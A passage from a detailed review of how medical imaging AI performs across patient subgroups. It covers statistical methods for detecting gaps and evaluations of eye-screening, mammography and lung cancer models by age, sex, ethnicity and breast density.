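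The raw resamples can't show how large a gap chance would produce, because each one contains the noise of the original sample plus new noise from the redrawing. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 groups with identical true performance, and calculated ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between the groups. None of the intervals contained the true value of zero.

Lotfinia and colleagues solve the problem by recentring. They subtract each group's value in the full test set from its value in a resample, then take the highest result minus the lowest. Suppose four groups have 40 cancers each, and a tool finds 29, 32, 33 and 35 of them, an observed gap of 15 percentage points. In one resample it finds 30, 31, 35 and 34. The changes are +1, −1, +2 and −1 cancers, so the recentred gap is 3 cancers out of 40, or 7.5 points. Over many resamples, the recentred gaps average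 about 13 points, and roughly a third of them are at least as large as the observed 15. That share is the p value, and one this large is no evidence of a real difference.

The same resamples also give the smallest gap that would have counted as significant. Lotfinia and colleagues call this the critical value and calculate it as the average of the recentred gaps plus 1.645 times their standard deviation. In the example it is about 22 points. If a study reports "no significant difference" with a critical value of 22 points, it could hardly have detected a smaller gap.

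### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit that runs 20 independent tests on a tool with no real gaps has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that with 20 tests a gap counts as significant only if p < 0.0025. The Holm version applies that limit only to the smallest p value and relaxes it slightly for each larger one in turn. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged gaps, whereas Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of any false alarm.

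Stricter significance thresholds require more patients. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, detecting a difference between 80% and 85% sensitivity takes about 1,700 cancers per group instead of 900. This is a reason to name a few important comparisons in advance. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software toolbox for subgroup analysis, warn against picking subgroups to test after seeing the results, because a correction for the reported tests can't account for all the comparisons made by eye.

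Their toolbox also runs fewer tests by comparing each subgroup with one opposite group instead of with every other subgroup. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This leaves out younger men and older women, so a gap may reflect sex, age or both.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Suppose a tool finds 32 of 40 cancers in each of two groups. Its measured sensitivity is 80% in both, so no statistical test will find a difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −17.5 to +17.5 percentage points, so the tool could be missing 15 more cancers in every 100 in one group than in the other.

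*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes a non-significant p value as only an absence of evidence for a difference. Medical researchers have long mistaken it for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test had found no significant difference. Only 23% of the reports used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

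The margin is the largest difference the researchers would call unimportant. According to *Through the looking glass*, showing equivalence requires the whole confidence interval for the difference (usually a 90% interval) to lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. Non-inferiority requires only that the interval exclude a disadvantage as large as the margin. This fits most questions about subgroups, because few people would object if a tool worked better for the minority.

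If the true sensitivity is 80% in both groups, showing non-inferiority within 5 points takes about 1,000 cancers per group (again with 80% power, and using a 95% interval). At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that is about 126,000 women per group. A 10-point margin takes only about 250 cancers and 31,000 women per group, so researchers with a small dataset will be tempted to use it. But with that margin, a tool could pass while missing up to 10 more of every 100 cancers in one group than in the other. Whether that is acceptable is a question for clinicians and patients more than for statisticians.

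To measure accuracy in every group, a study has to be large enough to include enough cases of the rarest outcome in the smallest group. If a group makes up 5% of the women screened, a study would need about 2.25 million participants to include 900 cancers from that group, far more than the 461,818 women in the German study described earlier. Collecting stored images of cancers from that group at several hospitals would require fewer participants, because sensitivity can be measured without healthy people. However, cancers from hospital archives may be larger or more obvious than those screening has to find.

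Some methods make better use of the data for groups that remain small. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses an ordinary large-sample test to compare the share of people flagged in each group where the group is big enough, and a Bayesian method where it isn't. Another option is shrinkage, which pulls a small group's estimate towards the average of similar groups. This makes extreme estimates rarer, but it can also hide a tool's poor performance in a small group.

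### Audits that fail without a warning

The synthetic data in *KAISEN* cover 16 diseases and contain disparities that the researchers planted. The audit's main measure is the larger of the sensitivity gap and the false positive rate gap.

The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the age group with the fewest cases contained about 30 sick people, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. The lack of significance is therefore no evidence that the tool is equally accurate across age groups. Of the 15 characteristics tested, 12 had gaps smaller than the minimum detectable for them. These minimums are cautious and can be too high, because the formula uses the smallest group even when the gap is between larger ones. Even so, several of the 12 characteristics had significant gaps for every disease.

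Another part of the audit tests for the cause of a gap. To evaluate it, the researchers planted bias by inflating certain clinical measurements, called proxy columns, for the disadvantaged group, so that the model relied on misleading values. The audit replaces those values with ones typical of the reference group and measures how much the predictions change. It classified all 144 test cases correctly when it was given the right columns and at most one cause was present.

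The researchers then gave it unrelated columns in 48 runs that all had a bias planted in the model. It identified the bias in none of them, and its output contained no sign that the analysis had failed. In 36 runs it reported "no material disparity". In the other 12 it gave errors in the diagnoses as the cause, which would lead an investigator to check the diagnoses instead of the model.

Experiments on artificial data can't show how often real audits fail like this. Still, they are a good reason for auditors who detect no gap to report the number of sick people in the smallest group, the smallest detectable gap, and the columns they examined.

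### Older Black women, "Asian" patients and missing labels

An audit by ethnicity and a separate audit by age can both miss a problem that affects older Black women. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 10% of whom are Black, and 30% of the Black women are over 70. If cancer is equally common in all groups, at 8 per 1,000, there are 80 cancers among Black women, 24 of them in the over-70s. The tool might find 14 of those 24 (58%) and 50 of the 56 cancers in younger Black women (89%). Its overall sensitivity for Black women would then be 80%, the same as for everyone else.

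Testing the combined group would show the problem, but with 24 cancers the interval is about 40 points wide. Four age bands, two sexes and five ethnic categories make 40 groups, and most will be smaller than this one. In *KAISEN*, the combination of race and insurance had an average gap of 70 points, larger than that of any single characteristic. Its smallest group contained about three sick people, so the smallest detectable gap was 102 points, and no gap can exceed 100. The researchers had not planned tests for combinations and did not present the 70-point gap as a finding.

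Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, found the same shortage in real intensive-care records. The study looks for the subgroups where two models that predict death differ most in AUC. This is different from measuring a gap between groups, but the statistical problem is similar. Among the 158 subgroups chosen in advance, 75% of those defined by one characteristic had enough patients, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

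Heart patients aged 80 and over had the highest combined score for disagreement and severity, but at 581 people the group was too small by the study's own standard. A ranking of the subgroups in one part of the data had almost no relation to a ranking by disagreement in another part (a correlation of 0.03), so the top places in the first ranking largely reflected chance.

Leaving out small groups avoids reporting unreliable numbers, and Sutariya and Petersen let users set a minimum group size. Lum and colleagues object that this may further marginalise the people left out. A reasonable compromise is to report results for small groups with their uncertainty intervals, but draw no conclusions from those results.

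Broad race categories also hide differences between the groups within them. The Radiological Society of North America's *Addressing AI and Health Inequities in Radiology* describes how Paul Yi's team at the University of Maryland tested chest X-ray models on data that recorded patients' ethnicity or country of origin in more detail. Among patients labelled "Asian", underdiagnosis ranged from 23.1% in Korean patients (95% interval 18.7 to 27.6) to 33.2% in Indian patients (29.1 to 37.1). Variation within the broad categories was often larger than variation between them.

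The 10-point gap is between the lowest and highest of several groups, so chance has inflated it somewhat. But it is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so most of it is probably real. A single figure for "Asian" patients would have described neither group well. Splitting the category leaves fewer sick people in each group, though, so this requires a large dataset.

Patient records often don't include ethnicity. Excluding the patients whose ethnicity is missing is safe only if the tool works as well for them as for others in their ethnic group, which is hard to check without knowing their group. American researchers sometimes estimate ethnicity with BISG, which uses surname and address to calculate the probability that a person would identify with each of six groups. A missed cancer in a woman with a 70% probability of being Black then counts as 0.7 of a missed cancer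 among Black women.

Gaps measured between estimated groups can be badly off. If the tool misses 30% of cancers in one group and 20% in the other, and 30% of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other, the measured rates will be 27% and 23%, so a true gap of 10 points will appear as 4. The error can also make the gap look too large if the tool works worse in certain neighbourhoods, since a person's address affects their estimated probability of belonging to each group. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) separates this error from ordinary sampling noise and derives limits on its size. A larger sample reduces the noise but not the error from guessing group membership.

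### Subgroups that nobody recorded

A tool may perform worst on groups that the records don't identify. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* searched for such groups in 223,228 chest X-rays, using a model that detects an enlarged heart. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups, based on features extracted by a general-purpose image model and the heart model's own prediction. To guard against finding patterns that exist only by chance, they formed the clusters on one part of the data, measured performance on another, and applied a Bonferroni correction.

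Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the 15 clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded information such as sex, age, race and type of image. The clusters depended more on how the X-ray was taken, for example from the front or the side, than on who the patient was. One cluster consisted mainly of men with a high body mass index, and the model detected about a tenth of the enlarged hearts in that cluster. Several other clusters did not correspond to any recorded characteristic.

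However, the comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the heart model's prediction helps to form the clusters. Images with high scores therefore tend to be grouped together, and at a shared threshold such a cluster will have high sensitivity and low specificity regardless of its other characteristics. The cluster with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of 2%. It was also the only cluster whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining images, but a group with similar scores tends to have a low AUC anyway.

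The researchers also tested the method on altered X-rays. They added a hospital tag, a bright vertical line, both or neither, in a way that misled the model, and the algorithm separated all four combinations without being told about them. So it can find a strong hidden influence. When a cluster matches nothing in the records, they recommend that a specialist look through its images for something the patients have in common.

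## How do eye and breast screening tools perform by age, sex and ethnicity?

Eye and breast screening programmes keep the images they take, so researchers can run a classifier on hundreds of thousands of routine examinations and compare its results with diagnoses doctors have already made. A few of these evaluations include enough cases of disease to compare accuracy directly between age groups and between ethnic groups.

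### Eight eye-screening systems in north-east London

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in people of working age. England therefore invites people with diabetes to have their retinas photographed every year or two. Up to three trained graders examine the photographs and decide who needs a hospital appointment.

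In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could take over the first step of this grading. They invited 25 companies to submit a classifier, and eight took part. The team ran all eight classifiers on about 1.2 million images from 202,886 visits to the North East London programme in 2021 and 2022. White patients made 32% of the visits, Black patients 17% and South Asian patients 39%. The companies never saw the graders' decisions, and none had used these images to develop its software. The National Health Service (NHS) and two charities paid for the study.

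The reference standard was the final human grade for the worse eye. Patients have "referable" disease if they have moderate to severe retinopathy, proliferative retinopathy (the most advanced stage, in which new vessels grow) or maculopathy (damage near the centre of the retina). There were 24,479 such cases.

Rudnicka and colleagues envision human graders checking only the photographs that a system flags. A false alarm would therefore take a few minutes of a grader's time, while a missed patient would wait until the next screening visit. The systems flag any sign of retinopathy, including mild disease that needs no referral, as well as photographs they can't read. Many of the flags among people without referable disease are therefore correct detections of mild retinopathy. One system, MONA, flagged 4% of people with no retinopathy and 44% of those with mild retinopathy and no maculopathy.

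Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems had high sensitivity for the more serious grades, "with equitable performance across population subgroups". Their results for these grades mostly support this. Across the eight systems, sensitivity ranged from 96.7% to 99.8% for moderate-to-severe disease and from 95.8% to 99.5% for proliferative disease. Within each system, it usually varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups, but by up to 7 points when the oldest patients were included. The researchers chose the study's size, about 200,000 visits, to measure detection of proliferative disease precisely in the three main ethnic groups.

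Rudnicka and colleagues' *Supplementary appendix* contains at least one exception. For moderate-to-severe disease without maculopathy, a system called DRISTi detected 96.7% of cases in White patients (missing 10 of 299) but 86.3% in Black patients (missing 22 of 161). This is one comparison among hundreds, but the difference is more than three times its standard error. It is much less visible in the main results, which combine these patients with those who also have maculopathy.

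The more serious grades make up only 24% of referable cases. The other 76% are patients with mild retinopathy and maculopathy, for whom the systems' performance differs much more between groups.

### Ethnicity

The table compares White patients with Black patients, and patients under 30 with those aged 75 and over. It excludes visits for which the human graders found the photographs ungradable. Each pair of figures follows the order in the column heading.

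| System | Flagged without referable disease: White, Black | Sensitivity: White, Black | Flagged without referable disease: under 30, 75+ | Sensitivity: under 30, 75+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 54.4%, 37.8% | 91.0%, 83.9% | 27.2%, 66.4% | 79.4%, 88.9% |
| EyeArt | 35.8%, 48.1% | 97.8%, 98.5% | 44.6%, 56.2% | 99.2%, 97.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 62.4%, 56.7% | 96.4%, 94.2% | 47.6%, 68.1% | 97.3%, 93.7% |
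| MONA | 10.0%, 16.3% | 82.5%, 84.0% | 14.4%, 16.9% | 90.2%, 76.2% |
| NEC | 70.5%, 69.3% | 99.1%, 98.2% | 83.5%, 77.5% | 99.8%, 97.9% |
| OphtAI | 25.2%, 26.7% | 92.4%, 87.4% | 24.2%, 35.8% | 97.3%, 85.2% |
| Remidio | 17.2%, 21.8% | 87.8%, 85.3% | 20.4%, 28.3% | 92.3%, 82.2% |
| Retmarker | 32.5%, 23.6% | 87.6%, 80.3% | 35.4%, 40.4% | 89.8%, 81.9% |

Among patients without referable disease, DRISTi flagged 54.4% of White patients and 37.8% of Black patients, while EyeArt flagged 35.8% and 48.1%. All the systems processed the same photographs, so differences between the patients or the cameras can't by themselves explain why the two systems differ in which group they flagged more often. The explanation must involve the software, for example its training data or its threshold. A health service can therefore learn little about one product from another product's results.

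DRISTi's sensitivity for referable disease was also lower in Black patients, at 83.9% against 91.0% in White patients. A downward shift in Black patients' scores would produce both the fewer false alarms and the additional missed cases. If the scores of people with and without referable disease follow normal curves of equal spread, DRISTi's figures imply an AUC of about 0.81 in White patients and 0.82 in Black patients. This rough calculation suggests that DRISTi ranks patients about equally well in both groups but gives Black patients lower scores.

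Differences in age and disease severity explain little of DRISTi's gap between White and Black patients. White patients in the programme were older, and DRISTi flags older people more often. But if it flagged people of the same age equally often in every ethnic group, the age difference would produce only about 3 of the 17 points between the two flag rates. Referable disease was also milder on average in Black patients, and milder disease is harder to detect. But among patients with mild retinopathy and maculopathy, DRISTi still found 87.7% of cases in White patients and 80.4% in Black patients.

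EyeCheckup, NEC and Retmarker had the same pattern as DRISTi, although the difference was very small for NEC. MONA resembled EyeArt, with more false alarms and slightly higher sensitivity in Black patients. OphtAI and Remidio did worse for Black patients on both measures. OphtAI found 87.4% of referable cases in Black patients, compared with 92.4% in White patients. The milder disease in Black patients would explain only about 1 of those 5 percentage points. OphtAI's false-alarm rate was also slightly higher in Black patients.

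Results for South Asian patients were usually between those for White and Black patients, or close to those for Black patients. For example, DRISTi flagged 38.5% of South Asian patients without referable disease and had a sensitivity of 86.4% in this group.

Differences between the sexes were much smaller. In all eight systems, the share of people flagged without referable disease differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between women and men. Sensitivity was 0.3 to 2.5 points lower in women for DRISTi, EyeArt, EyeCheckup and MONA. This is probably partly because women had milder disease, as 80% of their referable cases were mild retinopathy with maculopathy, compared with 73% of men's.

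### Older patients and unreadable photographs

The pattern for age was different. MONA found 90.2% of referable cases in patients under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 and over. It wrongly flagged 14.4% of the younger patients without referable disease and 16.9% of the older ones. A score shift can't explain this, because it would move both rates in the same direction. Under the same normal-curve assumption as before, the implied AUC falls from about 0.95 in the younger group to 0.88 in the older one, so MONA is worse at telling older patients with referable disease from those without it.

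Six of the eight systems had both lower sensitivity and more false alarms in the older group. DRISTi had higher sensitivity but far more false alarms in that group, while NEC had slightly lower sensitivity and slightly fewer false alarms. The youngest group had only 480 referable cases, so its sensitivities are less certain than the others, with a margin of error of up to about 4 points in either direction.

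Human graders also miss more cases in older patients. Rudnicka and colleagues checked how often the first grader had correctly referred people with active proliferative disease at two London programmes between 2014 and 2022. The rate fell from 99.4% in the youngest patients to 91.7% in those aged 75 and over, while ethnic groups differed by only about 1 percentage point. The researchers think poor photographs are the likely cause, because older people more often have cataracts or small pupils. The age gap therefore looks less like a fault of the software, although these patients' disease is still missed.

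The comparison also somewhat favours the human graders. A second grader checks only 10% of the visits that the first grader considers free of retinopathy, so the first grader's answer becomes the reference standard for most of the rest.

Ungradable photographs make the age gap much larger. Human graders found 6.8% of visits ungradable in patients aged 75 and over, compared with 1.0% in those under 30. Under the programme's rules, a specialist grader reviews these patients and decides whether they need a hospital examination, so a classifier used as a first filter should flag them. EyeArt flagged 96% of all ungradable visits, but MONA flagged 36%. Among patients aged 75 and over, MONA passed about 1,500 ungradable visits as free of disease.

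Rudnicka and colleagues report sensitivity both with and without ungradable visits. When ungradable visits count as cases the system should flag, MONA's sensitivity is 87.4% under age 30 and 59.1% at 75 and over, a gap of 28 points. Excluding those visits reduces the gap to 14 points, which reflects the software's ability to recognise retinopathy. The 28-point gap is closer to what would happen to patients who attend.

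The researchers also tried a rule that sends a patient to a human grader if the system flags the photographs or the patient's eyesight is 6/12 or worse (the person can read at 6 metres only what someone with normal sight can read at 12). With ungradable visits excluded, this rule almost closed MONA's age gap, with sensitivity of 91.0% in the youngest group and 88.9% in the oldest. It also increased the share of the oldest patients flagged without referable disease from 16.9% to 46.6%.

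Few of the missed cases were urgent. Among 18,887 referable cases in people with good eyesight, each system missed 5 to 24 that doctors had urgently referred to hospital for retinopathy.

These eight products may also be better than average. Most of the invited companies did not take part, and some said they withdrew because they doubted their software would perform well on the London data.

### Google's mammography system in five NHS services

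The largest British evaluations of breast screening mostly compare the classifier with a human reader within each group of women, rather than comparing the classifier's performance between groups.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, led by Google researchers, that tested a Google classifier on mammograms from five NHS services. The mammograms came from 115,973 women aged 50 to 70, most of whom had attended screening in 2015 or 2016. The researchers followed the women for 39 months, which allowed them to count 336 interval cancers and 789 cancers found at the next screen three years later, as well as the 876 detected at the original screen.

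By this strict standard, the classifier had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities look low because many of the later cancers were small or invisible at the first screen. The classifier's sensitivity is 91.3% when only cancers detected at that screen are counted.

For each subgroup, the researchers tested whether they could rule out the classifier being more than 5 percentage points worse than the first reader. For specificity, they could rule this out in every subgroup, and the classifier's specificity was significantly higher than the reader's in women aged 50 to 54 and in women at their first screen. For sensitivity, they could not rule it out in two subgroups. In women from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, the classifier's estimated sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, but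 the interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. In women of mixed ethnicity, its sensitivity was 4.8 points lower, a difference of one cancer among the 21 in that group.

Kelly and colleagues report no systematic disparities. This is reassuring about replacing a human reader with the classifier, but it doesn't establish that the classifier works equally well for everyone. If both the reader and the classifier found 60% of cancers in White women and 45% in Asian women, this kind of comparison between the two would show no disparity.

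In their calibration analysis, which did compare groups with each other, the researchers found that the classifier "somewhat overcalled" Asian women and women aged 50 to 59, meaning that a given score corresponded to less cancer in these women than in others. This happened mostly at thresholds outside the range the study used, so it may have had little effect on the results, but it could matter to a service that chose a different threshold.

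The study population may also differ from the women who attend screening. To be sure that women without a diagnosis were free of cancer, Kelly and colleagues excluded most of those who had no later screen. They acknowledge that this may have removed women who couldn't attend regularly for social or economic reasons. Ethnicity records were also incomplete.

### A threshold that no longer fitted

In the winter of 2023–24, Kelly and colleagues connected the same classifier to two London screening services with 12 sites. It processed 9,266 women's mammograms as they arrived, but the radiologists didn't see its results and they didn't affect anyone's care.

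The team had set the classifier's thresholds using data from about 2016, and these thresholds were far too low. At one service, the classifier would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, it would have recalled 12.3%, compared with 5.3% for the reader. After about two weeks, the team raised both thresholds, and the classifier's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at both services.

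The classifier still ranked women as well as before. Its AUC, calculated for each breast separately, was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. But its scores had risen over time, probably partly because of newer X-ray machines. In the older data, it had recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those examined on an older Hologic model. Such a shift could also create a gap between ethnic groups if clinics in some neighbourhoods replaced their machines before others.

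A new threshold changes the error rates in every group, possibly by different amounts, so the subgroup results from the older data may no longer apply. The researchers could not check this. They adjusted the thresholds mainly to achieve an acceptable overall recall rate, because they did not yet know which women had cancer. Screening eventually found 73 cancers among the 9,266 women, too few to divide by ethnicity or age.

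Kelly and colleagues estimate that a proper test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup, which they equate to about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. That number of examinations seems too low, because at the study's own rate of 7.6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, finding that many cancers would take about 20,000 to 26,000.

### AI as the second reader

British programmes would probably use such a classifier to replace one of the two human readers. If the classifier and the remaining reader disagreed, other readers would decide, a step called arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with Google's classifier on stored mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated the cases as they would in practice. Google employees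 were again among the researchers.

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the classifier and 48.0% with two human readers, over a similar 39-month period. Specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The researchers saw "no notable differences" between the two arrangements in any subgroup. The largest shortfall in sensitivity with the classifier in any ethnic category was 6.0 percentage points (interval 12.7 points lower to 0.6 higher), among women whose ethnicity wasn't recorded.

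Warren and colleagues' study included 723 cancers, and 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300. Comparing both arrangements in the same women is more precise than comparing separate groups, but differences could still easily go undetected in subgroups this small.

The study also doesn't seem to be independent of the larger one by Kelly and colleagues. Its two centres appear to be among the five services in that study, and for one of them the numbers of each kind of cancer are identical in both studies.

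In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrators overruled most of the additional correct flags gained by pairing a classifier with the first reader. Before arbitration, the classifier or the first reader had flagged 32.4% of the women who later developed an interval cancer, compared with 15.4% for the two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. A classifier that detected more early cancers in one ethnic group could therefore lose most of that advantage at arbitration, and the arbitrators' own errors could also differ between groups.

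### ARIES

*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025), known as the ARIES study, is a third and still larger British evaluation. It used 306,839 mammography examinations from London, Devon and Gateshead between 2017 and 2021. The company behind the classifier ran the evaluation. Kheiron developed the classifier, DeepHealth now sells it, and several of the paper's authors worked for these companies.

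The researchers simulated two ways of using the classifier as a second reader. In both, a human second reader examined the images whenever the classifier disagreed with the first reader. The main results are cancers detected per 1,000 examinations and the positive predictive value of a recall, rather than sensitivity.

| Group | Cancers detected per 1,000, two human readers | Cancers detected per 1,000, with AI | Predictive value, two human readers |
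|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 12.8% |
| 60 and over | 10.2 | 10.0 | 26.2% |
| White | 9.9 | 9.6 | 19.6% |
| Non-White | 8.0 | 7.9 | 17.5% |

The AI column shows the version that saved more reading time, and the other version had almost the same results. Oberije and colleagues conclude that the AI arrangements had the same disparities as human reading and did not make them worse. Predictive value improved by 0.6 to 1.9 points in every age, density and ethnic group.

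The simulation made a result like this likely. The researchers could not identify cancers that neither the original readers nor later events had revealed, and the classifier could not lead to new diagnoses in women screened years earlier. When the classifier disagreed with the first reader, the second reader's original decision applied. A cancer could drop out of the results mainly when the first reader and the classifier both missed it and the second reader had found it. The AI figures therefore could not move far from the human ones in any group.

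The number of cancers detected also depends on how common cancer is. The lower figure for non-White women could mean that they had fewer cancers, that they were younger, or that screening missed more of their cancers. Interval cancers would help distinguish these explanations, but the study had only 377. Ethnicity data came only from the London centre, and "non-White" combined 33,505 examinations of Asian women, 19,273 of Black women and 12,282 of women with mixed or other ethnicity. A problem affecting only Black women could easily go unnoticed in the combined figure.

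Oberije and colleagues argue that equal results for all groups may be impossible because groups differ biologically, and that AI should be judged by whether it leaves any group worse off than current care does. That is a reasonable minimum for a service deciding whether to replace a human reader with AI, but a classifier can meet it while reproducing every inequality in current care.

### Who gets a false alarm in the United States

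Many American clinics use digital breast tomosynthesis, in which a computer combines X-ray images taken from several angles into thin slices. Brown-Mulry, Isaac, Lee and their colleagues tested a commercial classifier on 167,860 of these exams and published the results in *Nature Communications* in 2026. An earlier version of the study, *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025), names the product as Lunit INSIGHT DBT and says the data came from Emory University in Atlanta. At least one of its authors is affiliated with the company Lunit.

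Brown-Mulry and colleagues compared the classifier's performance between demographic groups and described it as "robust" across them. Overall, the AUC was 0.91 and sensitivity was 73%. They found much larger differences by breast density and type of cancer. Sensitivity was 63% in women with dense breasts. It was 55% for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and 85% for cancers that appeared as a mass.

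The study included only cancers that screening had detected, 1,368 in total. It left out cancers that the radiologists missed, which are more common in dense breasts, so the classifier's true sensitivity in dense breasts is probably below 63%. The study would also overestimate sensitivity for any other group whose cancers radiologists miss more often.

Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) at Duke University in North Carolina looked only at false alarms. In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, they ran a classifier approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on tomosynthesis examinations from nearly 5,000 women without cancer. According to AJMC (2024), the examinations dated from 2016 to 2019, and the researchers randomly selected women from four groups: White, Black, Asian and Hispanic.

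Black women had 1.5 times the odds of a false-positive score compared with White women, and Asian women had 0.7 times the odds. Compared with women in their fifties, those aged 71 to 80 had 1.9 times the odds, and those aged 41 to 50 had 0.6 times. The classifier also scored each woman's risk of cancer in the following year, and women with extremely dense breasts were more likely to get a false positive on that score.

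None of the women in Nguyen and colleagues' data had cancer, so the results include no sensitivities and can't be used to determine whether the classifier gives Black women higher scores overall or is worse at ranking those with cancer above those without.

American radiologists reading without AI show the opposite age pattern. In *Outcomes by Race in Breast Cancer Screening With Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which covers several hundred thousand women, the recall rate with tomosynthesis fell from about 11% at ages 40 to 44 to about 6% at ages 70 to 79. Black women had a slightly lower recall rate than White women, 6.8% against 7.4%. If a clinic relied heavily on a classifier like the one at Duke, more of the healthy women it called back might therefore be older or Black.

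The British studies by Google and Kheiron reported no worrying disparities, whereas the Duke researchers, who don't work for a vendor, found clear differences. The company-led studies mainly tested whether AI was worse than a human reader in the same group, while the Duke study tested whether AI performed equally well across groups. Both findings could be correct for the same product, so commercial interest is too simple an explanation for the disagreement.

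### Why breast density complicates comparisons by age

Breasts consist of fat, which looks dark on an X-ray, and glandular and fibrous tissue, which looks white. A breast with a lot of white tissue is called dense. Tumours also look white, so dense tissue can hide them, and overlapping patches of it can look like a tumour. Density therefore tends to increase both missed cancers and false alarms.

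Breast density tends to fall with age, as fat replaces glandular tissue, and it varies between racial groups. A tool that performs worse on dense breasts will tend to perform worse in younger women, even if it doesn't use age. Suppose its sensitivity is 63% in dense breasts and 80% in others, regardless of age. If 60% of women with cancer in their early fifties have dense breasts, and 30% of those over 65 do, sensitivity will be about 70% in the younger group and 75% in the older one.

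Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, tried to separate these influences using Emory data. They trained a model to distinguish normal patches of a mammogram from patches that a radiologist had marked as suspicious, then used regression to estimate the effects of race, age and density together on its errors. The risk of a false positive was 1.9 times as high in the second-densest of four categories as in the reference category, and 2.5 times as high in the densest. Neither race nor age significantly predicted false positives after adjustment for density.

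The study by Woo and colleagues shows how a difference between ages or races could come from the tissue in the image, but it doesn't refute the Duke result. It tested a research model on small image patches matched for race and density, and more than 90% of the patches showed tissue that nobody had biopsied.

Whether to adjust for breast density depends on the purpose of the comparison. Adjusting shows whether the tool works equally well for women of different ages with similar breast density, which helps developers find the fault. Unadjusted results are needed to see how many cancers the tool misses in younger women, and those misses matter to patients whether or not density explains them.

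Younger and older women's mammograms also differ in more than density. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) examined 24,427 screens at Johns Hopkins, an American university hospital where radiologists already used a classifier called Transpara. Among cancer-free women, Transpara placed 2.7% of those with no previous breast procedure in its highest risk category, compared with 5.9% of those who had had breast surgery and 6.2% of those with a small metal clip left from a biopsy.

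Sensitivity was about 90% or slightly higher in all three groups when intermediate scores also counted as flags, although the surgery and clip groups had only 21 and 20 cancers. Women who had previously had surgery were 68 on average, eight years older than those with no previous procedure, and had denser breasts. Scars and clips could therefore raise the false alarm rate in older women even if age itself had no effect. Adjusting for density alone would not have removed this difference in this hospital.

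## How do lung cancer and chest X-ray models perform by age, sex and race?

Lung cancer screening uses low-dose computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional image of the chest from many X-rays. An ordinary chest X-ray is a single flat image taken for many reasons, and it isn't a standard screening test for lung cancer. But hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays along with the patients' age, sex and sometimes race, and much of the debate over performance gaps between patient groups in medical imaging has been about these images.

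### Three lung cancer models on one American trial

*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 5,911 CT scans from 3,492 participants in the National Lung Screening Trial. Between 2002 and 2007, the trial screened Americans aged 55 to 74 who had smoked at least 30 pack-years, the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years. The 581 scans from participants who received a lung cancer diagnosis counted as malignant.

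Sybil is a neural network that uses the whole scan to estimate the risk of lung cancer over each of the next six years. Gaur and colleagues used its score for the first year. Venkadesh21, also a neural network, uses only small cubes around nodules (spots in the lung tissue) that a radiologist and two trained students had marked. PanCan2b, which the British Thoracic Society recommends, is a much simpler statistical formula that combines the size and type of the nodules with factors such as age, sex and family history.

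For each model, the table gives results at a single threshold, which Gaur and colleagues chose so that the model's specificity was 90% over all the scans.

| Groups compared | Model | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, men | Sybil | 0.88, 0.81 | 66%, 53% | 10%, 10% |
| Women, men | Venkadesh21 | 0.89, 0.89 | 71%, 66% | 10%, 10% |
| Women, men | PanCan2b | 0.78, 0.79 | 47%, 33% | 12%, 9% |
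| White, Black | Sybil | 0.84, 0.83 | 59%, 43% | 10%, 8% |
| White, Black | Venkadesh21 | 0.89, 0.82 | 69%, 39% | 10%, 7% |
| White, Black | PanCan2b | 0.78, 0.75 | 38%, 36% | 10%, 12% |
| 61 and under, over 61 | Sybil | 0.85, 0.84 | 53%, 61% | 8%, 11% |
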